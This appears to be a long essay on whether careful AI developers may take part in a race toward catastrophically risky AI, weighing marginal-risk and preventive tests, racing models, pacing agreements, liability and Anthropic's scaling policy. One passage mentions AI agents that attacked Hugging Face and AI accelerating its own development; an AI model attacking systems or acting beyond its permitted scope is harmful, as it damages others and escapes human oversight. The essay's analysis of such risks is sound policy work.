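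The person at risk might even ask for someone careful to take the developer's place in the race. In a similar case, a prisoner faces a marksman who kills 90% of the time. You can take the marksman's place and aim to miss, but your rifle is so unreliable that you will still kill the prisoner 70% of the time. The prisoner would want you to do it, and it would be hard to condemn you if he died. Your choice is easier to defend than the careful developer's because you would replace the marksman completely, whereas the careful developer leaves two careless rivals in the race and makes it slightly more likely that somebody reaches the dangerous level.

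### Comparisons with careless laboratories and murder

Krueger compares AI developers with laboratories that make viruses more dangerous for research, in the post against marginal risk that prompted the three-developer example. Suppose your laboratory's poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, and you then learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger thinks this obviously does not make your conduct acceptable.

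He is right, but the preventive test gives the same answer, because closing your laboratory would prevent almost the full 1% when the risks are small and independent. A closer comparison would be a safer laboratory that takes over the careless one's funding. If the safer laboratory had a 0.5% monthly risk and the careless one then closed, the total risk would fall by half. People who condemned the first laboratory might well approve of this one, although it too could cause a pandemic.

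A reader of Krueger's post similarly objected that few people at AI companies defend their work by saying they add only a little to the risk, because they think they are reducing it. Krueger answered that he was criticising marginal risk as an accepted standard, and the way it is used to justify dangerous behaviour, rather than any individual's reasons for taking a job. His comparison works well against a company that says it adds little risk, but it doesn't answer one that has good evidence that it reduces the risk on balance.

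Other critics compare the industry to a group of would-be murderers. If several people plan to kill Bob, it is still wrong for you to try to kill him in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. Likewise, they say, it is wrong for a company to build something that could kill everyone just because its rivals are building more dangerous versions. Defenders of taking part reply that Bob normally lives if you leave him alone, whereas everyone may die even if a careful developer stops.

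That reply is weaker than it looks, since other people are already trying to kill Bob in the example. A more important difference is that a murderer wants Bob dead, while a careful developer is trying to avoid a catastrophe. The developer's conduct is closer to taking a reckless risk than to murder, and the marksman example suggests that a deadly risk can be justified if it lowers the danger to the same person.

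Critics also argue, less directly, that the prohibition should be a firm rule because people who allow themselves to lie or kill whenever the benefits seem large enough often misjudge those benefits and may encourage others to do the same. Defenders answer that ordinary rules developed for ordinary situations and may fail when catastrophe is already likely. They point out that many people who regard nuclear weapons as terrible do not want their own country to disarm alone. Some critics accept that nuclear weapons raise the same problem, and think unilateral disarmament might be the ethical choice.

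Neither side can settle this argument by pointing out that the same people are at risk either way. A rule that exists because people misjudge consequences is just as useful in that case. It would stop being useful only if the developer's estimates were unusually trustworthy.

### Asking the people at risk

Häggström imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to open. The driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. They would obviously say no. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has an even stronger duty to hold back, because billions of lives are at stake, nobody can reliably estimate the danger, and the company has not asked the people it would put at risk.

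The passengers would answer differently if the bridge were collapsing. If they had an 86.4% chance of dying by staying and an 82.7% chance by jumping, most of them would tell the driver to jump. Häggström's example shows that a driver may not risk his passengers' lives for a minor convenience, but in the hard case taking the risk improves the chance of survival.

Defenders of taking part often compare it to surgery. A surgeon may operate on someone with a deadly illness even though the operation could kill the patient. Critics reply that the surgeon needs the patient's consent, and that operating without it would be wrong even if it improved the patient's chances.

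Doctors operate on unconscious patients in an emergency, when they have no time to ask and good reason to think the patient would agree. An AI developer can't use the emergency as an excuse if people were able to answer and it had years to ask them but chose not to.

Consent is much harder to define for eight billion people. If each person had a veto, one refusal could stop almost any large project, including useful ones. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that anything less than a veto should not count as informed consent, because some people would have no way to opt out. Häggström therefore thinks medical consent is the wrong model, but he thinks companies still need democratic approval from a well-informed public. He would want elections in which the risks from AI were a central issue, and he says we have had nothing like that.

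A careful developer can't excuse its failure to get the public's consent by pointing out that its rivals didn't get it either. It also can't assume that people would consent just because a risk of 82.7% is lower than one of 86.4%. People might prefer to stop all three developers, and they may be able to do so through governments, so the company can't treat its rivals' conduct as fixed when it guesses what the public would accept.

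Some critics who make the comparison with murder would be less severe towards a company that behaved very differently. It would announce loudly that it was building something that might kill everyone, demand that governments shut down the whole industry, and spend a lot of money lobbying for this. If governments still did nothing, it would carry on and try to make the outcome better. On one sympathetic reading, the company would be asking for consent. This consent would be imperfect, because a government's inaction may not reflect what its people want, but people would at least have a chance to choose an industry-wide shutdown, which no developer can bring about alone.

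### Condemning the situation without withdrawing from it

Carlsmith, who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help shape the character of Anthropic's models, accepts much of the case against AI companies. He thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He says everyone who works there should face this directly. He also thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

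Yet he does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down. His judgment that no company *should be able* to impose the risk is about what the rules ought to be, which is a separate question from what one company should do when those rules don't exist. In the same way, Jim could believe that no captain should have the power to make such an offer and still have to decide how to respond to it.

But Williams warns that examples like Jim's tend to hide how people got into a situation and what else they could do. Jim came to the town by accident, while AI companies helped create the race that they now cite as a reason for staying in it. They also have more options than Jim, who can only accept or refuse. A company that got into the hard case by racing would still have to choose between 86.4% and 82.7%, but it would deserve much less sympathy if it then caused the catastrophe.

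Carlsmith's defence of individual employees is less developed. He says that someone who joins a harmful organization should normally expect to add to the harm, though a person's own work can reduce it instead. He recognizes that even when it does, working there might break a moral rule, or might be wrong under decision theories on which people should choose policies for everyone who reasons as they do. He reports a "reasonably strong intuition" that some safety researchers at AI companies are doing the right thing, but leaves the full argument for another time.

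That intuition is plausible for somebody who makes dangerous systems safer and has little influence over whether the company builds them. It gives less support to a decision to build them. One reader of Carlsmith's post thought Carlsmith had fully justified *not* joining Anthropic and then reached the opposite conclusion. The reader also objected that Carlsmith could have worked against the company from outside, for example by seeking an international treaty. This objection applies especially to people like Carlsmith whose skills would be useful elsewhere. Carlsmith does say that one of his main uncertainties is whether he could do more good in another job.

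### Rules between the two tests

One option between a complete ban on causing harm and a simple comparison of total risks is to cap the probability that the developer itself causes a catastrophe. Häggström discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson put his own at 2%.

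Aaronson's figure concerns AI development as a whole. If we used it as a cap on a single developer, the careful developer would fail, because its chance of causing the catastrophe is 23.15%. It would need a failure rate of about 6% to pass. Such a strict cap can also forbid very useful participation. With a failure rate of 10%, the developer would lower the total risk from 86.4% to about 62.8%, but its 3.3% chance of causing the catastrophe would still exceed the cap.

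The cap can also be too lenient. Häggström points out that at 2% each, humanity would probably be extinct after a few dozen releases, so the cap, like a limit on marginal risk, would have to cover many releases together. A careless developer could also satisfy the cap just because it has many competitors. If fifty equally careless developers were in the race, each with the same 80% chance of reaching the dangerous level, each would have an own-cause probability of only 1.8%. It would make more sense to limit the chance that a developer's system fails *if it comes first*, which doesn't fall when more rivals join.

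Another possible rule would forbid a developer from running a serious risk of causing a catastrophe unless doing so reduces the total risk by a large amount. This would explain why Jim may shoot, since he saves nineteen of the twenty prisoners. The careful developer removes only about 4% of the existing risk. To reduce the risk by ten percentage points, its system would need a failure rate of at most about 51%. If the rule required halving the risk, even a nearly perfect system would not meet it, because the two careless rivals would still contribute 59.52 percentage points.

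A fixed threshold of this kind ignores how likely the developer is to cause the harm. A developer with a 1% chance of causing it shouldn't need as large a benefit as one with a 23% chance. One proposed principle for companies racing to build artificial general intelligence deals with this by requiring overwhelming evidence that the benefits of a risky action exceed its harms, perhaps by a factor of ten.

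The careful developer falls far short of a factor of ten, though the size of the gap depends on what we count as harm. If we compare all the risk it removes from its rivals with all the risk from its own system, the ratio is 26.88 to 23.15, or about 1.2, and the developer would need a failure rate of about 8% to reach ten. If we compare only the catastrophes it prevents with those that would not otherwise have happened, the ratio is about 1.9, and a failure rate of about 30% would be enough to reach ten.

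Critics worry that the tenfold margin would rarely let honest companies act, even when acting would help. The person who proposed it later gave up the figure as a measure of extinction risk and preferred something closer to 95% confidence that the action is beneficial, after allowing for bias. Unlike the tenfold margin, which requires a very large benefit even when the estimates are certain, a confidence rule allows actions with a small benefit if there is good evidence that the benefit is real.

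The careful developer passes the confidence rule if we know the figures in the example are correct. Suppose instead that 70% is only its best estimate of its own failure rate, with a standard error of ten percentage points, and that we know everything else exactly. Taking part lowers the total risk if the true rate is below 81.3%. On a normal distribution, the chance of this is about 87%, so the developer fails the rule. To pass, it would need a best estimate of about 65% or lower.

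| Rule | Result for the careful developer | Failure rate it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Own-cause probability of at most 2% | 23.15% | About 6% |
| Total risk falls by at least 10 points | 3.7 points | About 51% |
| Tenfold benefit, counting all the risk from its own system | 1.2 to 1 | About 8% |
| Tenfold benefit, counting only deaths that would not otherwise happen | 1.9 to 1 | About 30% |
| 95% confidence that taking part lowers the risk, with a standard error of ten points | 87% | Best estimate of about 65% |

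The confidence rule seems easiest to defend when the same people are at risk either way. They have an interest in both lowering the risk and not relying on a bad estimate. The stricter rules may still be right for someone who thinks that causing a catastrophe is much worse than allowing one. But these rules can increase everyone's chance of dying, so their defenders need to explain why the people at risk should want them. One possible reason is that no company can be trusted to apply a milder rule fairly.

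### Letting companies judge their own replaceability

The argument for taking part is strongest when rivals are close, careless and impossible to stop. A company with billions of dollars at stake has a strong financial incentive to believe this about its rivals and to think well of its own safeguards. Carlsmith calls it a bad justification to say that others will build the technology anyway and that one wants to be part of the action. But someone with that motive can easily offer a more respectable argument.

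The history of the industry gives some grounds for suspicion. According to Häggström, Google DeepMind began with the aim of creating superintelligence to benefit humanity. The founders of OpenAI had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. Some of these founders may have been right about their rivals, but at most one of them can have been starting the safest company. Häggström thinks the belief that someone else will build the technology helps to explain why companies continue, but he warns that explaining their conduct does not excuse it.

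A fairly small bias could decide the hard case. Suppose the careful developer makes the same estimate of 70%, but companies usually underestimate their own failure rates by five points. The developer should then correct its estimate to 75%. The chance that taking part lowers the total risk then falls from 87% to about 74%. If its system is no safer than its rivals' systems, taking part raises the risk by 2.88 points, though the developer sincerely believes that taking part lowers the risk by 3.7 points.

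Employees can misjudge their own replaceability too. Carlsmith notes that a salary or shares in the company may make someone less willing to harm its profits, and that this matters most for people who can influence its decisions about safety. Working among colleagues who share the company's outlook can also change a person's beliefs. He hopes to limit these effects by staying in touch with people who disagree and by making sure he could comfortably afford to leave or have his shares fall in value. These precautions are sensible, but outsiders can't check whether they work.

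Carlsmith feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, and this is part of his case for the company. However, he recognizes that the comparison should include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might have improved safety at other companies or worked for governments. If a company has hired many of the people most worried about AI, its rivals may look careless partly because those people no longer work for them. Comparing the company with its rivals as they are now would then be wrong, because its disappearance could make them safer.

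Some people who refuse to take part also judge replaceability unfairly. Someone who has given up a well-paid job may want to believe that leaving slowed the race, and a critic who has never had such an offer loses nothing by calling for refusal. Glover's point about possessive virtue applies to them. But their mistakes are less dangerous to other people than a company's mistake about its own safety, at least when their departure would have changed little.

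The people who judge whether a developer is replaceable should include some who neither profit from the answer nor depend on the developer for their jobs. They would need to see the developer's evidence about its own system and its assumptions about its rivals. The developer could also write down in advance what would change its mind, such as a lead of more than six months over the nearest rival or a realistic chance of an international halt. This would make it harder to keep finding new reasons why somebody else would have built the system anyway.

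## What happens when every developer applies the same test

A developer that considers itself replaceable usually has rivals that can claim the same. If they all apply the preventive test, each leaves out the risk that the others would create anyway, so most of the total risk goes uncounted.

### Dividing the total among the developers

In the three-developer example, when every system fails 90% of the time, the three marginal risks of 2.88 percentage points add up to 8.64 points, although the total risk is 89.28%. A regulator that added up honest reports of marginal risk would therefore miss more than 80 points. The missing risk comes from catastrophes that would still happen no matter which one of the developers withdrew, so no developer counts them.

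Adding the developers one at a time does give the right total. The first adds 72 points, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88. But the developers are identical, so the size of each contribution depends only on the order. A developer that says its rivals are already taking part is in effect claiming to be third, and all three can claim this.

In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result without choosing an order. We average each participant's contribution over every possible order. Each developer comes first, second and third equally often, so its Shapley share is

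(72 + 14.4 + 2.88) ÷ 3 = 29.76 points

The three shares add up to 89.28 points. Each share equals the developer's own-cause probability, but only because the developers are identical. The two measures differ for the careful developer, whose system fails 70% of the time. It would add 56 points on its own and 4.8 if it joined one careless rival, but would remove 3.73 if it joined two, so its Shapley share is about 19 points. This is less than its own-cause probability of 23.15% because the Shapley share credits it for displacing its rivals.

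Shapley shares are a reasonable way to split costs such as those of a compensation fund, since no company can pay less by claiming to have entered last. But they are a poor guide to what a developer should do, because the careful developer has a share of 19 points even though the risk would rise if it left.

The philosopher Derek Parfit makes a similar point about benefits in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Four people can together rescue a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself. If you go elsewhere, a fifth person will take your place at the mine. Your equal share of the rescue would be 25 lives, but you should save the ten, because the miners will survive either way.

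A Shapley share also does not measure blame, because the formula leaves out what each company knew, how hard it tried to avoid harm and whether it started the race.

### When every developer thinks it is the careful one

Suppose each of the three developers believes that its own system fails 70% of the time and that its rivals' systems fail 90% of the time. Each calculates that taking part lowers the risk from 86.4% to 82.67%, so all three take part. If every system in fact fails 90% of the time, the risk is 89.28%, whereas it would have been zero if no developer had taken part.

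The developers could make this mistake by underestimating their rivals' safeguards, even if each judged its own correctly. If all three systems really fail 70% of the time, the total risk is 69.44%, and any one developer could lower it to 67.2% by withdrawing.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous scientific discovery. If they each follow their own judgment, the step happens as soon as one of them is too optimistic. Suppose publishing would do harm and each scientist has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that somebody publishes is 27% with three scientists and 65% with ten.

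The careful developer would fail the preventive test with no rivals or only one careless rival, but it passes with two. Two overconfident companies can therefore give a third a good reason to join them, even if the third company's estimates are all correct.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest three remedies. The people involved can share their evidence and decide together. Each can correct his own estimate, since someone who is about to act when nobody else would is probably too optimistic. Or each can defer to the group or to an agreed procedure, even when he disagrees with the result.

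The second remedy needs some adjustment for AI companies, because their rivals are already going ahead. They could instead correct for the fact that every company thinks it is the careful one. Suppose exactly one of the three developers has a 70% failure rate, the other two have 90%, and all three make equally credible claims to be the safe one. A developer then has a one-in-three chance of lowering the risk by 3.73 points and a two-in-three chance of raising it by 5.87 points. On average, taking part adds

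(1/3 × −3.73) + (2/3 × 5.87) ≈ +2.7 points

So a company needs evidence of its carefulness that its rivals couldn't match. Deferring to the group doesn't help much if the group consists only of AI companies, since they all have the same incentive to continue. A government or an independent panel would be a better judge.

### Acts that do harm only together

Parfit also discusses two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither makes the victim worse off, since the other shot would have killed him anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself.

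To decide who belongs to the set, Parfit uses the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The victim would also have survived if both killers and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire is not in the smallest group. In the three-developer example, the risk disappears only if all three withhold, so all three belong to the group. None of them can excuse itself by saying that it added only 2.88 points.

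Parfit's argument is less persuasive when the rivals will continue no matter what the developer does. Neither killer's shot helps the victim, but the careful developer lowers everyone's risk by 3.7 points by taking part. The mine rescue suggests that we should take other people's conduct as given when we can't change it, and on that reasoning the careful developer may take part. It should still be willing to stop if its rivals would stop too.

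Nor should a developer assume that nobody will cooperate just because one rival won't. Suppose two of the three developers are careful, with failure rates of 70%, while the third is careless, with a failure rate of 90%, and will never stop. The total risk depends on what the two careful developers do:

| | Second careful developer takes part | Second careful developer withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **First careful developer takes part** | 76.1% | 76.8% |
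| **First careful developer withholds** | 76.8% | 72% |

If both take part, the risk would rise if either one left alone, but it would fall by about four points if both left. Each therefore passes the preventive test without misjudging anything, even though together they make the catastrophe more likely. They would get the right answer if they applied the test to themselves as a pair, which they can do even if the careless developer refuses to stop.

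This happens when the careful developers' failure rate is between about 64% and 74%. At lower rates the pair reduces the risk by taking part, and at higher rates neither developer passes the preventive test while the other is taking part.

### When only careful developers hold back

If every developer refused to run any serious chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be no catastrophe, but careless companies won't apply this causal test. Suppose there are two careful developers, who fail only 10% of the time, and one careless developer. If all three take part, the total risk is about 36%. If the careful developers apply a strict causal test and withdraw, the risk doubles to 72%, and the careless developer decides how fast AI advances and how much testing it gets.

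A company that stays in the race may also lead its rivals to behave better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says he founded the company partly on the theory that it could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without Anthropic. This applies the preventive test to a whole company. He says he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them, and that those companies then became much more interested in the same practices.

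Amodei admits that this influence works best when a developer is in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. His evidence from recruitment shows at most that rivals copied some practices. To show that Anthropic lowers the total risk, he would also need to show that the copied practices reduce risk by more than the extra speed increases it.

### How racing reduces safety

In the examples so far, each developer's failure rate is fixed. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman let the competitors choose how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability level that depends partly on luck, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its system is safe equals its safety level. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival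 wins safely, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, its rival can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so the rival's best payoff from winning is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving its rival a reason to undercut it is therefore

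s = Δ ÷ e

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and the greatest possible enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and there is an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 60%. If it is 0.2 or less, the leader can afford to be completely safe.

More teams can make the race more dangerous because the leader's advantage tends to shrink. If capabilities are spread randomly and evenly across a range, the average gap between the top two teams is a third of that range with two teams and an eleventh with ten. Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Safety inspectors should therefore avoid telling a company's rivals how far ahead or behind it is.

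*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) studies two firms whose only choice is when to release a model. Longer development makes a model better and safer, but the first firm to release gets a larger share of the market. The firms ignore the harm their models do to other people. Both would prefer to wait, but neither can trust the other to do so.

Suppose, using invented figures in Qi's formulas, that the first firm to release gets 60% of the market, firms discount future profits at 10% a year, and a model closes the gap to its best possible quality at a continuous rate of 100% a year. A firm with no rival would release after 2.4 years, when its model had reached 91% of that quality. With a rival, the first release comes after less than nine months, at 51%, and does almost 30 times as much harm as the release without a rival. A planner who gave harm the same weight as value to customers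 would wait about 2.6 years, so rivalry accounts for nearly all of the difference between the planner's timing and the first release in this example.

Qi concludes that a minimum standard for both firms can remove the incentive to release too early, because neither can gain by going below it. Qi also claims that a compulsory wait between announcing a model and releasing it would backfire, because firms would announce unfinished models sooner. This second claim doesn't seem to follow from Qi's assumptions. An equal wait for everyone reduces every payoff in the same proportion, so it should not change the best time to announce.

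The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Qi calls it preliminary. It also assumes that a better model is always safer. That may be true of bugs, but a model that is better at designing viruses could do more harm.

### Whether the race is a coordination problem

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Friedman argues in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that each company has an incentive to cut corners because it can't trust its rivals not to exploit its caution, even if all of them would prefer to put safety first. On this view, a careful company that races helps keep everyone in a situation nobody wants.

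Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, rejects this description. In July 2025 he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that too many of the companies don't want to slow down at all. He said some don't believe in the risks, and others may accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. He thinks these companies would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily.

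Karnofsky accepts that it can be wrong to do something, such as litter, when everyone would be better off if people who think alike all stopped. But he sees little or no correlation between his own choice and the choices of people who want to race. He also expects that if *everyone* who shared his worries left the industry, AI progress would slow only slightly and the result would be worse overall.

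The three-developer example shows how much depends on that "slightly". When the two careful developers with 70% failure rates left, the risk fell to 72% because the careless rival had a 20% chance of never reaching the dangerous level. If the rival were 99% certain to reach it, the careful pair's departure would instead raise the risk from about 78% to 89%. Karnofsky's conclusion is therefore reasonable if the remaining companies are almost sure to succeed without the people who leave. He has a large financial interest in Anthropic through his wife, who is its president, so it would be better to get that estimate from somebody else.

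Carlsmith's account of the same problem leaves more room for cooperation. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is going to rush, you have a reason to rush too. If it isn't, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may be reason enough not to.

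Carlsmith compares his example to a *stag hunt*, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and each will go after a hare if he expects the others to give up. Both outcomes are stable, so the result depends heavily on what the players expect of one another, and treating a rival's defection as inevitable may help to bring it about. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

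Carlsmith agrees with Karnofsky that some participants may rush whatever others do, which would make the situation neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. But the same race can also include participants whose best choice depends on what others do. In the example with one careless developer, the two careful ones are playing a stag hunt with each other, since each should withhold if the other withholds and take part if the other takes part. Karnofsky is right that they can't lower the careless developer's risk by setting a good example, but they can still coordinate with each other.

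### Changing what rivals would do

A developer that applies the preventive test takes its rivals' conduct as given, but it can also try to change that conduct. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The statement says that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

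The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts said the companies wanted rules that would bind all of them at once, with a neutral party to verify any slowdown. Under such rules, a developer that withheld its model could expect its rivals to hold back too.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thought the statement played down the danger. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes his objections but defends the mild wording because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the risks were or whether it was time to act. Preparing to cooperate is easier to support than slowing down, so the signatures are only weak evidence of what the companies would do.

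In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for a slower pace. He had become convinced that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a more capable group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators access like that of its employees, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
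2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Evaluators don't slow anyone down by themselves, but they can make it safer to rely on a rival's promise, which is what players in a stag hunt need. The commentator Zvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have since given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

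Suppose, with invented figures, that pacing gave companies enough time to cut their failure rates from 90% to 60%. If all three developers in the example joined, the total risk would fall from 89.28% to about 59.5%. If one stayed out and kept its 90% failure rate, the risk would be about 69.4%, as long as the other two were still as likely to come first. If staying out let that developer come first half the time, the risk would be about 74.4%. An incomplete agreement could still reduce the risk a great deal, unless it let the outsider come first most of the time or made it even less careful.

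On the day Amodei published his essay, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. Their agreement is some evidence against Karnofsky's picture of companies that don't want to slow down, but it commits them to little. Zvi reports that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed the July statement, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind, and that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing.

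Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

### Legal obstacles to pacing

Within a week, subscribers to the companies' AI services sued, claiming that the four companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to an agreement because it reduces the value that competition would have given customers. They don't object to each company deciding by itself to slow down for safety.

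A developer that relies on the preventive test can lawfully slow down alone, but this may do little good if its rivals carry on. If it arranges with them to slow down together, it takes a legal risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such an arrangement as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection.

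American antitrust officials have been sceptical about an exemption. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern. Existing guidance lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but it does not settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it.

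Critics reasonably worry about the companies' motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would enrich Anthropic by burdening smaller competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture because large companies can absorb its fixed costs more easily. A rule could enrich Anthropic and still reduce the risk of catastrophe, but the objection is a good reason to apply expensive requirements only to the most dangerous models and to let people outside the leading companies write them.

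At the end of November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of AI development and the use of new models to build their successors. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days, though it may lengthen this later, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

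The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is consistent with Amodei's view that competition limits what one company can do alone, but it doesn't prove that the company couldn't have waited longer. The leading companies had signed a voluntary White House agreement in September, but Ya Libnan found no new laws or real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. A developer applying the preventive test in December still had to assume that its rivals could continue.

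### Shared liability

A government could also change a developer's incentives by making it pay for disasters that its rivals cause. Friedman proposes that if one leading AI company causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other leading companies should cover the rest, each in proportion to its own riskiness. The proposal is modeled on the associations that American states use to step in when an insurer fails.

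Suppose three companies can each pay up to $200 billion, and one of them causes $500 billion of damage. It pays $200 billion, and the other two split the remaining $300 billion in proportion to how risky they are. If one is twice as risky as the other, they pay $200 billion and $100 billion. The victims recover all their losses, instead of the 40% that the first company could cover alone.

Each company would then have a financial reason to watch its rivals and share safety tools with them. The excuse that a rival would have caused the disaster anyway would also lose some of its appeal, because a company that withheld its own model could still have to pay for harm caused by the rival's. If withdrawing from the race ended a company's liability, some careful companies might leave for that reason. But if liability continued after withdrawal, a company could owe billions for harm from a race it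 had tried to stop.

The incentive also depends on the formula for riskiness. Friedman suggests estimating it from measures such as computing power and revenue from AI, but these reflect a company's size more than its caution. A large company with excellent safeguards could pay more than a small reckless one, and would save little by improving those safeguards. Independent safety assessments would give a better incentive, though companies would have a strong reason to dispute the results.

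Amodei prefers the ordinary principle that companies should pay according to their own fault, in addition to obeying safety regulations. This seems fairer to a careful company, but it gives that company no direct financial reason to prevent a rival's disaster. Fault-based liability also can't compensate all the victims if the company at fault runs out of money.

Shared liability has the same limit once the damage exceeds what the whole industry can pay. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI system could help someone spread a worse disease. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect compensation, so a company that cared only about its liability would have no reason to spend money preventing it.

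## The two tests in company policies and statutes

Until courts or legislatures settle what an AI company owes for a catastrophe, companies will mostly decide what to release under rules they wrote themselves. Anthropic's policy is the clearest example, because in February 2026 the company moved from a rule close to the causal test towards one based on the preventive test.

### Anthropic's original promise

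Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks below acceptable levels. This is a limit on absolute risk, and a rival's recklessness does not make Anthropic's own model any safer. An absolute limit also avoids the main weakness of a cap on own-cause probability, which is that the cap gets easier to meet as more rivals join the race. Under such a limit, the careful developer in the three-developer example, whose system fails 70% of the time, would have to stop.

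The policy used if-then commitments. If a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level. In May 2025 it activated the third level, ASL-3, mainly to guard against chemical and biological attacks by people with modest resources and expertise. It left the higher levels largely undefined.

The promise had an exception from the start. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research organization GovAI, describes how the first version, from 2023, made allowance for an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic could then loosen its own restrictions after consulting governments. The October 2024 version widened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another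 developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press for American regulation to reduce the total risk.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had suggested an escape clause of this kind in 2023. A developer that used it would have to say publicly that scaling up AI was no longer safe. Few companies want to tell their customers this. Requiring them to do so, instead of letting them lower their safeguards quietly, discourages them from using the clause and gives governments a reason to act.

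Anthropic's current policy keeps a milder form of the duty. The company says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution is limited. But it can do this in a long technical report that few people outside the field will read.

### Why Anthropic gave the promise up

Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the commitment to keep absolute risk acceptable whatever other developers did. The policy justifies this by arguing that if careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds three practical difficulties.

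One difficulty for Anthropic was that its tests gave ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Another difficulty was political, because governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Finally, one company alone might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organization RAND says that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

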